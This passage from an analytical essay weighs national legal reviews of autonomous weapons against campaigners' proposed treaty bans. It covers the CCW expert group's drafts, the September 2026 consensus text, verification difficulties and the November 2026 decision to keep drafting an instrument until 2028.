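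### How the campaigners and the ICRC respond

The NGO Article 36 objected in 2016 that a best-practices approach would place no obligations on states, and that remains true of all these proposals. Voluntary work may still have had some effect. Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and that France has issued instructions for reviewers, but cautions that it is hard to show the Geneva talks caused these changes. Those governments were presumably willing to improve, and a guide to good practice is much less likely to change a government that would rather not review its weapons at all.

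The NGO also complained that states wanted to share their review procedures but not the results. This is still largely correct, with the Netherlands as the clearest exception. The NGO added that even a published review would set no legal standard for other states. Published findings could still help states agree on a standard. The ICRC has suggested that states share how they reviewed existing weapons with autonomous functions, as evidence for where to set international limits.

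The campaigners' fear that work on reviews would delay a treaty was reasonable in 2016, when the United States called such work "an interim step" and, as Liivoja recalls, the loudest advocates of reviews opposed any binding measures. Reviews later took up a substantial part of the expert group's time, but this did not stop the group from drafting possible prohibitions and restrictions. By March 2026 Stop Killer Robots wanted the draft's section on reviews and testing to become part of a legally binding instrument.

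The ICRC has long taken a position between the two sides. In 2015 it welcomed states' attention to reviews, but said that states could not leave fundamental questions about the human role in the use of force "solely" to national reviewers. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) repeats the point that existing law restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

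Liivoja thinks this campaign for new rules has overshadowed the ICRC's role as guardian of the existing law, and calls the choice between reviews and new rules a false one. If states banned unpredictable weapons, for example, officials in each country would still have to test a proposed weapon and decide whether it was predictable enough. Liivoja expects any new rules to make almost no difference without effective national reviews.

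## What a treaty would add, and what it would leave unsolved

The treaty the campaigners want would contain two bans and a set of duties. The NGO Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, gives the fullest outline. The first ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people directly. Users of other autonomous weapons would have to understand what would trigger the system to apply force, assess the place where they plan to use it, and limit how long and over how wide an area it operates. The second ban would cover any system with which users could not meet these requirements, for example because its behaviour is too unpredictable.

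### From a blanket ban to bans and duties

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a simpler measure, a ban on developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons", meaning machines outside meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots launched the following year with the same demand. The current proposal starts from the wider category of all autonomous weapons. Armed forces have used some of these for decades, so the proposal has to permit some of them.

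The NGO's example of a permitted weapon is an anti-missile system such as Iron Dome. Its operators know what makes it fire and control where and for how long it runs, and it attacks missiles rather than people. According to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC also jointly called for bans and restrictions in August 2026, but did not call for a blanket ban.

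The change partly answers the objection that a general ban would outlaw weapons with lawful uses. It also gives national reviewers more to do, because someone must decide whether users can understand a particular system "sufficiently". The NGO's outline leaves that decision entirely to the state that wants the weapon.

### Where weapons reviews would fit

The NGO wants a short treaty that sets general rules and leaves particular technologies to be assessed later, partly through weapons reviews. Its example is machine learning software that recognises an enemy tank. A reviewer would need to know how the software works and what its results mean for the whole weapon, and would then apply the agreed rule that users must understand what they are using. States could share good practice in such reviews once the treaty existed, whereas supporters of voluntary good practice would start with that sharing.

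The expert group's drafts treated reviews more loosely. The July 2024 draft said that states "should conduct legal reviews" to understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The NGO Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* addresses the sentences before and after this one, but not this one. The NGO was more concerned about the next sentence, which advised states to look for bias in the data used to train weapons. It replied that finding and reducing bias would not protect people well enough, and that states should ban systems that target people.

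By the following spring, Article 36 wanted a larger change. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a briefing for the March 2025 session, it complained that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects in the place where they would use it. It wanted the part on development rewritten so that any process had to produce weapons that users could understand. Reviewers could then check for that result as well as follow a procedure.

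The expert group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 18 December 2025) adopted the test in article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but provided only that states "should" carry out the review and left them free to decide whether to share their practice. Reaching Critical Will reported in January 2026 that a few participants thought reviews, testing and training ought to be obligatory.

Stop Killer Robots made the same objection in March 2026 and also wanted to delete the word "significant" from the draft's advice on modified weapons. The draft called for a new review when a change had a "significant" effect on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects, and the coalition feared that states would read the word too permissively. Deleting it would bring the draft closer to Britain's practice of reviewing any change in use or capability.

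A binding clause of this kind would mostly repeat a duty that parties to Additional Protocol I already have. It would matter more for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Türkiye, if they joined the new treaty.

### One munition, two reviews

To see what the proposed ban would change, suppose that two states, both parties to Additional Protocol I, are considering the same small loitering munition. It uses a camera and heat sensor to search for a human figure carrying a rifle, and it dives on the first match. Both states have honest, competent reviewers, who see the same test results. The munition correctly identified armed soldiers in 97 of 100 trials.

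State A plans to use the munition only at night, along a stretch of front that civilians left months ago. Its reviewers conclude that forces could use it lawfully there and approve it only for that use. State B's reviewers reject the munition because its software cannot tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects even where there are no civilians. Existing law does not specify how much of this judgment a person must make, so both states can reach their conclusions in good faith.

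The proposed ban would require both states to reject the munition because it targets people, regardless of its accuracy or how empty State A's front is.

Much of State A's review process would stay the same. The state could still keep the review secret, and its reviewers would still answer to the ministry that wanted the munition. Under pressure, they might decide that the sensor really looks for rifles, which are military objects, and that the ban therefore does not apply. The treaty's drafters could close that gap, but State A would still be the first to judge what its weapon targets. A state that had not joined the treaty would not break it by buying the munition.

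The two states would also agree only while the munition targeted people. If the manufacturer retrained it to attack military lorries, their reviewers would have to decide whether users could understand and limit it well enough, and they might well disagree again. The ban on targeting people would be fairly clear, but reviewers applying the same rules on control could still reach different conclusions.

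### Whether a treaty would be easier to verify

A government that prefers national reviews can object that outsiders, who cannot check a secret review, cannot easily check whether a state is obeying a ban either. Article 36's own account of the technology strengthens this objection. It explained in 2024 that an armed drone may strike a target its operator has chosen, or the same drone may take its instructions from a separate computer and sensors. Only the second arrangement is an autonomous weapon, and an inspector who examined the drone alone could not tell which arrangement its owner used.

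Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that a treaty would still improve on reviews. It would set clear rules and stigmatize the banned weapons, which might influence even states that did not join. It could limit development and production as well as use. It would also simplify reviews, because officials would not have to argue over each banned weapon separately. These are good reasons to expect fewer violations, but they do not provide a way to detect violations that still occur.

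The best precedent is the 1995 protocol to the CCW on blinding lasers, which bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Before that, states disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them. A US Army legal opinion of 1988 concluded that forces could lawfully use lasers against enemy soldiers, while Sweden was pressing for a ban. The protocol settled the question for its members, much as the proposed ban would for States A and B. It has no inspectors, but blinding lasers have not become an ordinary weapon of war.

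The comparison has limits. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers and gave up little by renouncing these lasers, while autonomous weapons are already in use and several military powers want more of them. The protocol does not ban producing or possessing blinding lasers, so it does not support the hope that a treaty would stop development. A laser is also easier to define by its purpose than an autonomous weapon is. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group told its session on 4 September 2026 that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose. The test is instead what the system is "capable of doing", which software can change overnight.

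Proposals for checking compliance are limited. The expert group's December 2025 draft would have required states to investigate and report incidents through "internal mechanisms", but not to inform anyone abroad. Article 36 expected a treaty to include an article on national implementation and the suppression of violations. Neither its 2024 outline nor Stop Killer Robots' August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, includes an international inspectorate.

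In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that helped found Stop Killer Robots, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep sealed electronic records of each attack and of the human decision behind it. An international body could then examine the records if another state made an accusation. Governments would not have to hand over their source code, and Türkiye told the expert group that nothing in the group's text should require them to. The proposal would still depend on governments agreeing to open their records, and on the records being complete.

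The verification objection is strongest against the ban on systems that users cannot control, because outsiders would need the same technical evidence that states now withhold from published reviews. It is weaker against the ban on targeting people, because a sales brochure or software recovered from wreckage might show that a weapon's target profile is a person, whatever the weapon's accuracy. Film of a drone killing a soldier would prove less, since it would not show whether a human had chosen the target. Without inspectors, a treaty would be hard to verify, but it would give other governments and journalists a clearer standard for judging any evidence they found.

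### The text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed a text by consensus. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the text does not bind anyone. The day before, France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

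Paragraph 37, on legal reviews, appears to have changed from "should" to "must". In the transcript of the last formal session before adoption, Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs that use "must". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the word referred only to existing obligations and that each state would conduct the reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". No other delegation challenged this reading at the session. A day earlier, the chair had reworded what was probably the same paragraph to address "concerns over varying national obligations".

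The provision therefore sounds like a command but creates no new duty, even for states outside the Protocol.

The text's description of an autonomous weapon might affect reviews more. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it is broad enough to include sensors and analytical software that could feed into an attack. States might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon, as Britain already does in some cases, though Sari is unsure whether states intended this.

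The text has no ban on targeting people. The December draft had only advised states to restrict these weapons to "military objects". Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the recognition that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the rest of the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, or whether a system is predictable and explainable, which is much of what a reviewer of an autonomous weapon has to establish.

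The group also lost a paragraph directly relevant to the campaigners' hope of limiting production. In the December draft, it said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair removed it because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The chair suggested that the paragraph could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

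Russia and Austria accepted the same text but still disagreed about how much control people must keep. A week later, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The text therefore evidently does not supply the common rule that the campaigners consider missing.

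### The November decision, and who supports a treaty

The CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, reports that a clear majority first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. During the last night, the proposed "protocol" was changed to "an instrument", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped after Russia objected. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

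The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the group makes that recommendation by consensus, as it did with earlier ones, any state that opposes a treaty can block a recommendation for one.

Many states nevertheless support a treaty. The main counts, which measure different things, are in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, and *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the coalition's research arm, Automated Decision Research.

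| States | Counted by | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Automated Decision Research | General support for a legally binding instrument, expressed at any time since monitoring began |
| 98 | Stop Killer Robots | Support for a legally binding instrument halfway through the November 2026 conference |
| 76 | Automated Decision Research | Support, by 4 September 2026, for negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text |
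| 70 | Automated Decision Research | Those of the 76 that are among the CCW's 128 parties |

The 130 must include states outside the CCW, because the convention has fewer than 130 parties and some of them oppose a treaty. The 98 may be lower because it covers only CCW parties or states at the conference. Some of the 76 have not endorsed a binding instrument, and all of them were responding to versions of the text from before the last cuts. The "nearly 130 countries" in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) are a different group from any of these. They are the CCW's parties, which include Russia and the United States and agreed the September text by consensus.

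The 70 matter because a little-used procedure allows countries to get around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots explains that under article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. But not all of the 70 have said they would use this procedure. In September, 47 countries, most of them presumably among the 70, jointly said they were determined to seek "a consensus outcome".

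Willing states could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did over landmines. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* notes that a CCW protocol restricts the use of mines, while a separate treaty bans anti-personnel mines outright. The NGO has long favoured a forum that no single country can block, and Stop Killer Robots says the choice of forum matters less than starting negotiations. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but it could decline to join, and its own officials would then still decide which autonomous weapons are lawful.
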